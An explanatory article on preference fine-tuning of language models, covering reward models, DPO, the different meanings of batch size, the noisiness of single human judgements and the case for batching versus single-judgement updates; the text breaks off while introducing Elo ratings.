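# Updating a language model after every single human judgement: instability and the case for batching

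## Preference fine-tuning and the three meanings of batch size

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By then, the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of documents and, usually, to follow instructions from worked examples. People then read pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model so that answers like the chosen ones become more probable. The best-established family of methods is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

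Developers usually collect thousands of human judgements and train the model on them in groups, or batches. It is mathematically possible to update the model after every judgement, before anyone makes the next one, but practitioners tend to distrust this approach. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training the coding model of the editor Cursor on its users' reactions. They report that their training objective is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress. However, "batch" has at least three meanings in this field, and a system can have a batch of one in one sense and a batch of many thousands in another.

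### From a choice to a change in the weights

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. For any prompt, the weights determine a probability for every possible answer. Researchers call the model, viewed this way, the policy, and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.

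Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The policy writes two answers, one recommending cold water and blotting, the other a hot wash. A person picks the first. The record of this comparison, or judgement, holds the prompt, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The usual reason for asking people to compare is that raters often struggle to give an answer an accurate absolute score and find it easier to choose between two (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, *RLHF Workflow*, 2024). The choice is only relative. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that both answers may be wrong and the preferred one only less so.

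To learn from such a choice, training needs a formula that ties it to something adjustable. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

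Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Lambert stresses in *Reward Modeling* that only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula also allows for people sometimes picking the lower-scoring answer. Dong and colleagues concede that it may not capture the full complexity of human preference but consider it a useful approximation.

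### Two routes from the judgement to the policy

The older route goes through a second model. Developers take a copy of the language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, the score. This copy is the reward model, $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$ of its own. For one comparison its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

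If the reward model already puts the cold-water answer one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it has the hot wash one point ahead, the loss is 1.31. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. An optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, then moves the weights the other way. In the plainest version it subtracts the gradient multiplied by a small number, the learning rate $\eta$:

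$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta \, \nabla_\phi L(\phi)$$

Applying this rule once is called an optimizer step. Most work on language models uses more elaborate optimizers, such as Adam, which scale each weight's update using its past gradients.

So far the judgement has changed only the reward model. In a second stage the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim of this stage as

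$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could move toward kinds of answer for which the reward model's scores mean little. Dong and colleagues note that proximal policy optimization, the standard algorithm for this stage, needs four large models in memory at the same time.

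Methods on the newer route apply comparisons straight to the policy. The best known of these direct methods is direct preference optimization, or DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the same objective. For any scoring function $r$ the penalised problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which nobody can afford. But the equation can also be solved for the score, and this gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, both answers belong to the same prompt, and so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the policy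 and the reference:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy now does the reward model's job as well. Its implicit score for an answer, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The gradient for one comparison is

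$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The square bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the cold-water answer and lowers that of the hot-wash answer. The factor in front depends on how badly the policy's implicit scores currently rank the two. On the first step the policy equals the reference, so both implicit scores are zero and the factor is $\beta/2$ for every comparison, or 0.05 at the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose that training then makes each token of a 200-token preferred answer about 5% more probable and each token of an equally long rejected answer about 5% less probable. The implicit scores now differ by 2, and the factor has dropped to 0.012. This weighting matters in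 practice, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without it can cause the model to degenerate. DPO also uses very small learning rates. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, recalls that it became popular only after people worked out that it needed "surprisingly low learning rates", and Dong and colleagues used a peak of $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

On the direct route, the wool-jumper comparison produces a gradient for the policy, and a step on that gradient reflects only this one person's choice. On the reward-model route, the comparison slightly adjusts a scorer already trained on all earlier comparisons, and the policy then learns from the scorer's ratings. Those ratings can cover any number of new answers that no person has read.

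### Gradient batch, feedback batch, release interval

In papers on optimization, batch size means the number of examples whose gradients the optimizer adds up or averages before updating the weights once. For preference data, this is the gradient batch, the number of comparisons per update. When the comparisons train a reward model, the count applies to that model's updates, since the policy's updates combine scored answers instead of comparisons.

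*Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) uses "batch size" differently, to mean the number of dialogues in which the current model gathers feedback before its parameters change. This is the feedback batch, the number of comparisons that people make on answers from one fixed version of the policy. It determines how old the answers are by the time the policy learns from them, but not how many steps the optimizer takes on them or how it groups them.

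Dong and colleagues use "batch size" in both senses in one paper. Their algorithm has a "large batch size m for sparse updates", which in the experiments is 20,000 prompts in each of three iterations, with a reward model replacing the human judges. They also report a "global batch size of 128", which is the gradient batch. One pass over the pairs from a single iteration therefore takes roughly 156 optimizer steps, all on answers that the policy generated before the first step.

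Preference fine-tuning normally proceeds in rounds. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), each round consists of fitting the reward model to the comparisons, updating the policy against it, and sampling new pairs from the updated policy. When the judges are paid staff, the timing of rounds depends partly on contracts. Lambert describes vendors who deliver comparisons weekly over about six weeks, so a team that gives the judges a new model after each delivery has a feedback batch of one week's work.

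The release interval is the time between versions of the model that reach ordinary users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that most providers release a new model every few months, whereas Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of its code-completion model and collect the data for the next training step. Even with such a short interval, the feedback batch may be enormous. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million per interval, and even a small fraction of those would be far larger than most collections of human comparisons. Each piece of feedback is a user accepting or rejecting a single suggestion, so it is not strictly a comparison. For Composer, the model that Jackson and colleagues work on, a cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens of user interactions.

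If the release interval is counted in updates, so that an interval of one means users receive every new version, each of the three quantities can be one while the other two are large:

| Arrangement | Gradient batch | Feedback batch | Release interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version of the policy writes answers for 10,000 comparisons; training then takes one step per comparison and releases the result | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 updates |
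| Each new comparison triggers one step, which also includes 63 older comparisons from a store; a release follows every few months | 64 | 1 | thousands of updates |
| Users judge 10,000 pairs from the current version; training takes one step on all of them and releases the new version | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 update |

People who object to "updating on every judgement" might mean any of these, and their objections differ. Noise in a single gradient is a concern for the first arrangement but much less for the second, where 63 other comparisons share the step. Shipping an untested model is a concern only for the third. When the judges are users, the quantities are linked, because users can't judge a new policy until someone releases it to them. Paid judges can work with an internal version that the public never sees.

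### Four borderline cases

A program can compute gradients for 64 comparisons one at a time, add them up, and only then take a step. Engineers call this gradient accumulation and use it when a large batch does not fit into a graphics processor's memory. In the example in Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, part of the documentation of a widely used training library, a device handles eight examples at a time and repeats this four times before the optimizer acts, for an effective batch of 32. The update is the same as one large batch would give. The gradient batch in the program with 64 comparisons is therefore 64, even if the machine never holds more than one comparison in memory. Taking 64 separate steps would give a different result, because the optimizer would compute the second gradient at weights that the first step had already moved. With accumulation, the gradient batch is still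 64 even if the comparisons arrive live and the program processes each on arrival. The policy that writes the answers stays fixed until the step, so the feedback batch is 64 as well.

The label "online" can also mislead. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a system that updates its reward model and its policy after every 64 simulated choices. This is far more frequent than three rounds of 20,000, but the feedback is still batched. Lambert explains that in reinforcement learning, the related term "on-policy" strictly means that the data for an update came from the latest version of the policy, while people who collect preference data often mean only that it came from the current family of models.

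A third system takes one comparison and runs ten optimizer steps on it before collecting the next. Its gradient batch and feedback batch are both one, yet the policy moves much further than it would after a single step. The DPO factor shrinks as the gap between the implicit scores grows, which slows the movement but does not cap it. A description of any update schedule therefore needs the number of steps per feedback batch as well as the two batch sizes. Li and colleagues' two strategies also differ in this way, at larger batch sizes. One makes a single pass over each batch of dialogues, and the other trains to convergence on a batch as large as the whole dataset.

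In the last case the reward model changes after every judgement while the policy stays frozen. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, built a system close to this, with a feedback batch of 32 simulated judgements. After each batch they trained the reward model further on random draws from a store of up to 3,200 recent comparisons. The language model's weights did not change. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 candidate answers, and the system returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Feedback therefore quickly changes which answer the reader sees, but if none of the 100 candidates mentions cold water, no amount of feedback will add it.

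### The strict single-judgement update

In a single-judgement update, the optimizer takes one step on the policy using one comparison, and the updated policy then generates the next pair of answers. The gradient batch size, the feedback batch size and the number of steps per judgement all equal one. The release interval can be any length, though it needs to be short for a user who wants to see the effect of a correction. When training uses a reward model, the nearest equivalent is to take one step on the reward model and then immediately adjust the policy.

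*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives pseudocode for almost exactly this procedure. The loop draws a prompt, samples two answers from the current policy, obtains a preference between them, takes a step on the loss of a direct method such as DPO, and repeats. The pseudocode uses a batch size of one "for simplicity", but the experiments used 128. The judge was another language model, because the researchers considered human feedback at that pace prohibitively expensive. There seems to be no published run that updates a current large model after every single human judgement.

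Updating after every judgement has advantages, however. A correction takes effect at once, so the person who rejected the hot wash can ask about a silk scarf a minute later and get an answer from a model that has already taken the rejection into account. It may also use judges' time better. With 20,000 prompts in a feedback batch, many judges can end up rejecting the same bad habit, because the policy keeps it until the batch closes. After a single-judgement update, the next judge sees the improved model and can address whatever is still wrong with it. Li and colleagues compare the first approach to a teacher who asks a student one question and responds right away, and the second to a teacher who sets a long test and grades it all at the end.

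Even so, they chose large batches for their work with real people, partly for a practical reason. When many people talk to the model at once, each talks to a separate copy, and updating after every exchange would require keeping the copies synchronised. A busy service could update after every judgement only by making people take turns, because two people who judge at the same moment have both judged the old model. Updating after every judgement also means that bad judgements take effect immediately. If someone misreads the two answers and picks the worse one, the model updates on that mistake and the next user gets the result.

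## How noisy one human judgement is

How far a misread comparison moves the model depends on the gradient it produces, and that gradient has a simple form.

### The gradient of one comparison

For a reward model, write $\Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$ for the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. The loss $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ has the derivative $-\sigma(-\Delta)$ with respect to $\Delta$, so the chain rule gives

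$$\nabla_\phi L = -\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

This has the same two factors as the DPO gradient, apart from the $\beta$ in front of the latter.

The multiplier $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which papers on DPO call a weight, is the probability that the model's scores had assigned to the answer the judge rejected. If the scores implied a 95% chance that the cold-water answer would win, the multiplier is 0.05 when the judge picks that answer and 0.95 when the judge picks the hot wash.

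The square bracket sets the direction, but a small step along it only guarantees that the gap between the two scores grows. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that under DPO the gap can also widen while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. To first order, a step changes the log probability of the preferred answer in proportion to

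$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\|^2 - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The second term can be large when the two answers share much of their wording. If it exceeds the first, the preferred answer also becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses training on a single comparison and shows that an extra loss term for the preferred answer's own probability counteracts this, because it adds a multiple of the squared norm above.

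It helps to fix the pair of answers, A and B, and let only the judge vary. Let $t = 1$ if the judge picks A and $t = 0$ if the judge picks B. Let $q$ be the model's current probability that A wins, and $d$ the gradient of A's score minus the gradient of B's. Both cases then fit into one formula:

$$\nabla L = -(t - q)\, d$$

The judge supplies only $t$. On the first step of DPO, $q$ is one half, so the two possible choices produce steps of equal length in opposite directions. If a fraction $p$ of people prefer A, the average gradient is $-(p-q)\,d$, which is zero when $q = p$, but the individual gradients are not zero. With $p$ and $q$ both at 0.7, seven judges in ten move the model towards A with a multiplier of 0.3, and the other three move it towards B with a multiplier of 0.7. These updates cancel on average, but a model that already matches public opinion still moves after every judgement,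 and it moves furthest after a minority one. A minority judgement has the same effect whether the judge has caught the model in an error or clicked the wrong button.

### What varies from one comparison to the next

Much of the noise comes from the prompts rather than the people judging. The prompt largely determines $d$, so a comparison about wool has a different $d$ from one about tax returns. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, split the variance of the DPO gradient into a part from the multiplier and a part from the direction. On the first step every multiplier is one half, so all of the variance comes from the direction. They then trained a model for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4 instead of people, and recorded the gradient of each comparison. The variance of the gradient's norm was about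 three times as high for the most complex third of prompts as for the simplest third. When they sorted the pairs by the difference in quality between the two answers, the variance differed by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0, but the paper's labelling leaves it unclear whether it was higher for pairs with a small difference or a large one.

The two answers being compared are also sampled at random from the policy. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves an upper bound on the average DPO gradient for a prompt that depends on how much the probability of winning varies among pairs of sampled answers. If the policy's answers about wool are all about equally good, every pair is close to 50-50 and the average gradient has to be small. But a single judgement on one of those pairs still has a multiplier near one half, so it moves the policy anyway, and nearly all of that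 movement is noise. Lambert reproduces a pair of answers that ChatGPT once gave him to compare, so similar in content that a choice between them means little.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from a basic model, but only about 65% of the time when one policy had written both with a lot of randomness in its sampling. The second case is closer to the single-judgement update, where both answers always come from the same version of the policy.

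*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual votes in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have three to five judges per pair of answers. Excluding pairs on which no judge had more than a slight preference, judges disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, respectively. For example, judges split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Factual errors and other defects played a part in only 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects taste or an ambiguous prompt. Their method probably undercounts judges' mistakes, though, because the text of an answer doesn't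 show whether a judge misread it.

Asking the same person twice comes closer to measuring slips. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. When the first preference had been slight, they preferred the same answer again in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is small, so the 68.0% figure has a margin of error of about eleven points either way. People could also answer "about the same", so not every change was a reversal. Even so, people agreed with their own earlier answers about as often as different people agree with each other in other studies. Some apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals answering inconsistently.

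Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that on questions of value, some judges have no preference to report and make one up on the spot. Removing the least consistent judges from existing data reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A shift that large suggests that the inconsistent judges lean in a common direction.

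Averaging affects these kinds of noise differently. Independent slips matter less as more judgements are averaged. Differences of taste average out to the majority's taste, whereas a model that updates after every judgement leans towards long answers after one person and short ones after the next. Averaging forty judgements from one person evens out that person's slips but leaves their taste in the result. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation between annotators, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that most judges share, such as a tendency to favour whichever answer appears first. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes a parallel in reinforcement learning, where a critic (a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going) reduces noise but can also bias the gradient in a way that larger batches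 can't correct.

### How often people agree

Published agreement rates have stayed in a narrow range. The earliest figure below comes from the summarization study. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives separate rates for the people who produced its training data and for a second group who did not. The two figures from 2026 come from *HEART*, a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, in which three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports.

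| What people compared | Two judges agree | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (2020) | 72% | 83 to 17 |
| Answers to instructions, training labellers (2022) | 72.6% | 84 to 16 |
| Answers to instructions, second group (2022) | 77.3% | 87 to 13 |
| Emotional-support replies (2026) | 79.5% | 88 to 12 |
| Research reports (2026) | 71.4% | 83 to 17 |

Two judges who flipped coins would agree 50% of the time. The last column gives the split of opinion that would produce each agreement rate if every pair were equally contested. If each judge picks the more popular option with probability $p$, two independent judges agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 72% when $p$ is 0.83. Real pairs are a mixture of near-unanimous cases and toss-ups, and agreement also varies by subject. In the study of research reports, Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement,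 was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts.

That study treats its 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, but the bound is probably higher. On an 83-to-17 split, a model that always chose the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen judge 83% of the time. If training combines enough noisy labels, the model can predict people's judgements better than people predict each other's.

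### A question that splits people 70 to 30

If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a judgement is coded as $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, the mean is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Since the square of the label is always 1, the variance is $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$ and the standard deviation is about 0.92. *Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the same formulas for automated comparisons between solutions to routing problems. The signal-to-noise ratio of one label is $0.4/0.92$, or about 0.44, and the label favours the less popular answer 30% of the time.

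If we ask 64 people the same question and average their labels, the mean stays at 0.4 and the standard deviation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{64} = 8$, to about 0.11, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation rises to 3.5. A majority of the 64 would pick B less than once in a thousand trials.

Smaller groups help less. For an 83-to-17 split, taking the majority of three labels should raise agreement with an outside judge from 72% to about 78% if errors are independent. In the summarization study, the majority of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for one labeller, so the errors in that data were close to independent.

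A training batch of 64 comparisons normally covers 64 different prompts, which makes the gain much harder to predict. Each comparison has its own direction $d$, and labels reinforce each other only where these directions overlap. In the extreme case, the 64 questions have nothing in common, so all the directions are at right angles and, for simplicity, equally long. Averaging then divides both the signal and the noise of each comparison by 64. Each direction still has only one label, which is right 70% of the time, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 0.44 and the batch is no more reliable than a single comparison.

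Real batches fall between the two cases. A judgement about stain removal and one about tax returns share little content, but both may favour answers that warn the reader before an irreversible step. The labels add up along that shared direction, so the policy can learn the general habit from a batch far more reliably than any one fact about wool. Gradients from different comparisons can also partly cancel. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) cautions that the gradient norm of a whole batch includes this cancellation, so it does not show how large a typical single-comparison gradient is.

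### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, introduced a single number for the balance between signal and noise. Let $G$ be the average gradient over all examples and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. Its trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the variances of all the gradient's entries. The gradient noise scale is

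$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\|G\|^2}$$

Averaging $B$ independent examples divides the variance by $B$, so noise and signal are equally large when the batch size equals the noise scale. From a second-order approximation of the loss, they derive the best improvement that one step can achieve:

$$\Delta L(B) = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

Here $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement from a noise-free gradient, and $B_{\text{noise}}$ is a version of the noise scale that accounts for the curvature of the loss. It equals $B_{\text{simple}}$ if the curvature is the same in every direction.

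With a noise scale of 1,000, a batch of one achieves about 0.1% of the maximum improvement per step, a batch of 1,000 achieves half, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91%. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is far below the noise scale, but adds little when it is far above. However, a batch of one makes about twice as much progress per example as a batch of 1,000, if its step size is small enough to suit the noise. The noise scale therefore indicates the largest batch worth using, but not a minimum.

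At the start of training, the noise scale is $0.84/0.16$, or about 5, for a single 70-to-30 question asked repeatedly, and 99 for a 55-to-45 question. Varied prompts raise it much further, to about 6,250 for 1,000 unrelated questions that all split 70 to 30. The noise scale also rises as the model learns. On the single 70-to-30 question, it reaches 2,100 once the model gives A a 69% chance, because almost no signal remains. McCandlish and colleagues predicted this kind of growth, because the average gradient shrinks during training while the noise persists. In their experiments, the largest useful batch typically grew by a factor of ten or more over a run. It ranged across tasks from 20 images for a small image-compressing network to over 10 million observations for agents playing the video game Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted it to within roughly an order of magnitude.

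Later work on language models has weakened that link. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent and uniform curvature, and language-model training has neither. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the useful batch directly by continuing training from checkpoints of two models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, at different batch sizes and finding the largest batch that did not raise the loss. It started near zero and levelled off around 4,096 documents, several orders of magnitude above the noise scale. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 433 training runs and also found that the noise scale underestimates the useful batch for models that generate text or images, though by a smaller margin. It attributes part of the difference to Merrill and colleagues' more permissive definition of the useful batch. For image classification, the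 noise scale overestimated the useful batch, but this error largely disappeared under the 2018 definition. Preference training resembles both settings, since it trains a text generator or a close copy of one on a two-way classification problem. These results therefore don't show whether the noise scale would overestimate or underestimate the useful batch there.

Nobody seems to have published a noise scale for human comparisons. The closest figures are the variances that Li, Geng and colleagues recorded, but these describe the norms of single gradients and aren't divided by the squared average gradient. An indirect hint comes from reinforcement learning on a large language model, where *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the norm of the policy's gradient as the batch size $B$ grew from 256 to 2,048. The norm would shrink in proportion to $B^{-0.5}$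 if it were all noise and stay constant if it were all signal. The fitted exponent was $-0.471$, which implies that noise contributed over nine tenths of the squared norm. The training signal did not come from human comparisons, so the figure can't be applied to them. For DPO, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 32 to 128 comparisons per step as a rule of thumb and warns of severe gradient noise below 32.

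### One bit for hundreds of tokens

A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information. If the label is wrong 30% of the time, it conveys only about 0.12 bits about which answer the majority prefers. In ordinary language-model training, by contrast, every token of a document is a prediction target, so a 300-token passage supplies 300 targets. These targets overlap in content, but each one corrects the prediction at a specific position.

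DPO also computes a gradient for every token, so two answers of 200 tokens each give 400 gradients. The single judgement sets the sign and the multiplier for all of them. A judge who rejects the hot wash may have liked the same answer's advice to dry the jumper flat, but the update lowers the probability of the whole answer. If the judgement was a mistake, all 400 contributions have the wrong sign.

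McCandlish and colleagues expected noise scales to be smaller when each example carries more information, and their image-compressing networks did have much smaller ones than classifiers trained on the same pictures. Human comparisons carry little information each, so by that reasoning they should have a large noise scale for their task, though without a measurement this is a guess. Developers also discard some of the information they collect. Lambert notes that many interfaces ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but that reward-model training usually reduces the reply to a win or loss. A slight preference, which the same person may not repeat three days later, then counts as much as a strong one.

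## Averaging judgements compared with taking smaller steps

The usual argument for batching is that it reduces variance, which is true at a fixed learning rate. But a batch of 64 uses 64 judgements for one step, while updating after every judgement would take 64 steps. To compare the two fairly, we have to look at where the weights end up after the same 64 judgements, which depends on the size of the single steps.

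### Two ways to spend the same judgements

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the $i$-th comparison, $G$ the average gradient over all comparisons, and $V = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ the total variance of a single gradient. One step at learning rate $\eta$ on the average of $B$ comparisons changes the weights by

$$-\eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

The average change is $-\eta G$ and its variance is $\eta^2 V/B$. A single-comparison step at the same learning rate has the same average change, but its variance is $\eta^2 V$, or $B$ times as large.

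If we instead take $B$ single steps, each at learning rate $\eta/B$, and assume for now that the gradients barely change between steps, the updates add up to $-\frac{\eta}{B}g_1 - \frac{\eta}{B}g_2 - \dots - \frac{\eta}{B}g_B$, which is the same expression as before. Each step contributes a variance of $(\eta/B)^2 V$, so all $B$ steps contribute $\eta^2 V/B$.

| Schedule for $B$ comparisons | Average movement | Standard deviation |
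|---|---|---|
| One step at rate $\eta$ on the average gradient | $\eta \lVert G \rVert$ | $\eta\sqrt{V/B}$ |
| $B$ single steps at rate $\eta/B$ | $\eta \lVert G \rVert$ | $\eta\sqrt{V/B}$ |
| $B$ single steps at rate $\eta$ | $B\eta \lVert G \rVert$ | $\eta\sqrt{BV}$ |

In the last row, the batch size is one and the learning rate is unchanged. The weights then move $B$ times as far, and the random part of the movement is also $B$ times as large. The ratio of noise to signal is the same in every row because all three schedules use the same judgements.

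The relation between the first two rows is called the linear scaling rule. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) state that when the batch size is multiplied by $k$, the learning rate should be multiplied by $k$ too. Using this rule, they raised the batch from 256 images to 8,192, spread the work over 256 processors, and trained an image classifier in one hour instead of 29, with no loss of accuracy. When the batch shrinks from $B$ to one, the same rule gives a learning rate of $\eta/B$. *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that this adjustment is needed only because optimizers conventionally average the gradients in a batch. If they summed the gradients, each example would carry the same weight at every batch size with no change to the learning rate.

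### What the approximation leaves out

The gradients do change along the way, however, because each step moves the weights. To first order, the second gradient becomes $g_2 - \frac{\eta}{B} H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ is the Hessian of the second comparison's loss, a matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each weight moves. Carrying this through all $B$ steps gives

$$\theta_B = \theta_0 - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i + \frac{\eta^2}{B^2}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k + O(\eta^3)$$

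with every gradient and Hessian taken at the starting weights $\theta_0$. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive this expansion for training in small batches. The first two terms are exactly the batch step. The double sum pairs the Hessian of each comparison with the gradients of all earlier ones, so it depends on the order in which the judgements arrive.

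The double sum has $B(B-1)/2$ terms, so for large $B$ its size is roughly $\eta^2/2$ times a typical $H_j g_k$. The difference therefore doesn't vanish when the same movement is divided into more, smaller steps. Many small steps follow the slope of the loss as it changes, while one large step uses only the slope at the starting point.

Suppose a reward model starts at 50-50 on the question that splits people 70 to 30, and a judgement at the full learning rate moves the gap between the two scores by $t - q$, or half a point at first. One step on the average of 64 judgements moves the gap by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.057. With 64 single steps at a sixty-fourth of the rate, the average movement is about 0.177 and the standard deviation about 0.051. The average is slightly smaller because the model's probability for A rises from 50% to 54% along the way, so later votes for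 A move the gap less. In the batch, all 64 corrections are calculated from the model as it was at the start. *Revisiting Small Batch Training* therefore treats the large batch as an approximation of the single steps, since it uses outdated gradients so that they can be computed in parallel.

The approximation is good only while the weights change little over one batch. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) expresses this condition as a limit on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which must stay well below a critical value. Goyal and colleagues call the assumption of unchanged gradients a strong one and name two cases where it fails. Early in training, the network changes too fast, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data. Beyond about 8,000 images per batch, accuracy fell quickly whatever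 they did. Both failures occur with large batches at high learning rates, so reducing the batch to one comparison and lowering the learning rate proportionally avoids them.

Smith and colleagues also averaged the order-dependent term over all possible orders. They found that, on average, training in small batches behaves like smooth descent on a slightly different loss, with an added penalty on the squared size of each batch's gradient. This penalty favours weights that individual batches would change little. Their result ignores third-order terms, which they admit is an extreme approximation when a run has many batches, so it is of little use for estimating the size of the effect in practice.

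### Elo ratings

Chess players have lived with single-comparison updates for over sixty years. The Elo system gives each player a rating $R$, and after a game between A and B it applies

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A), \qquad E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

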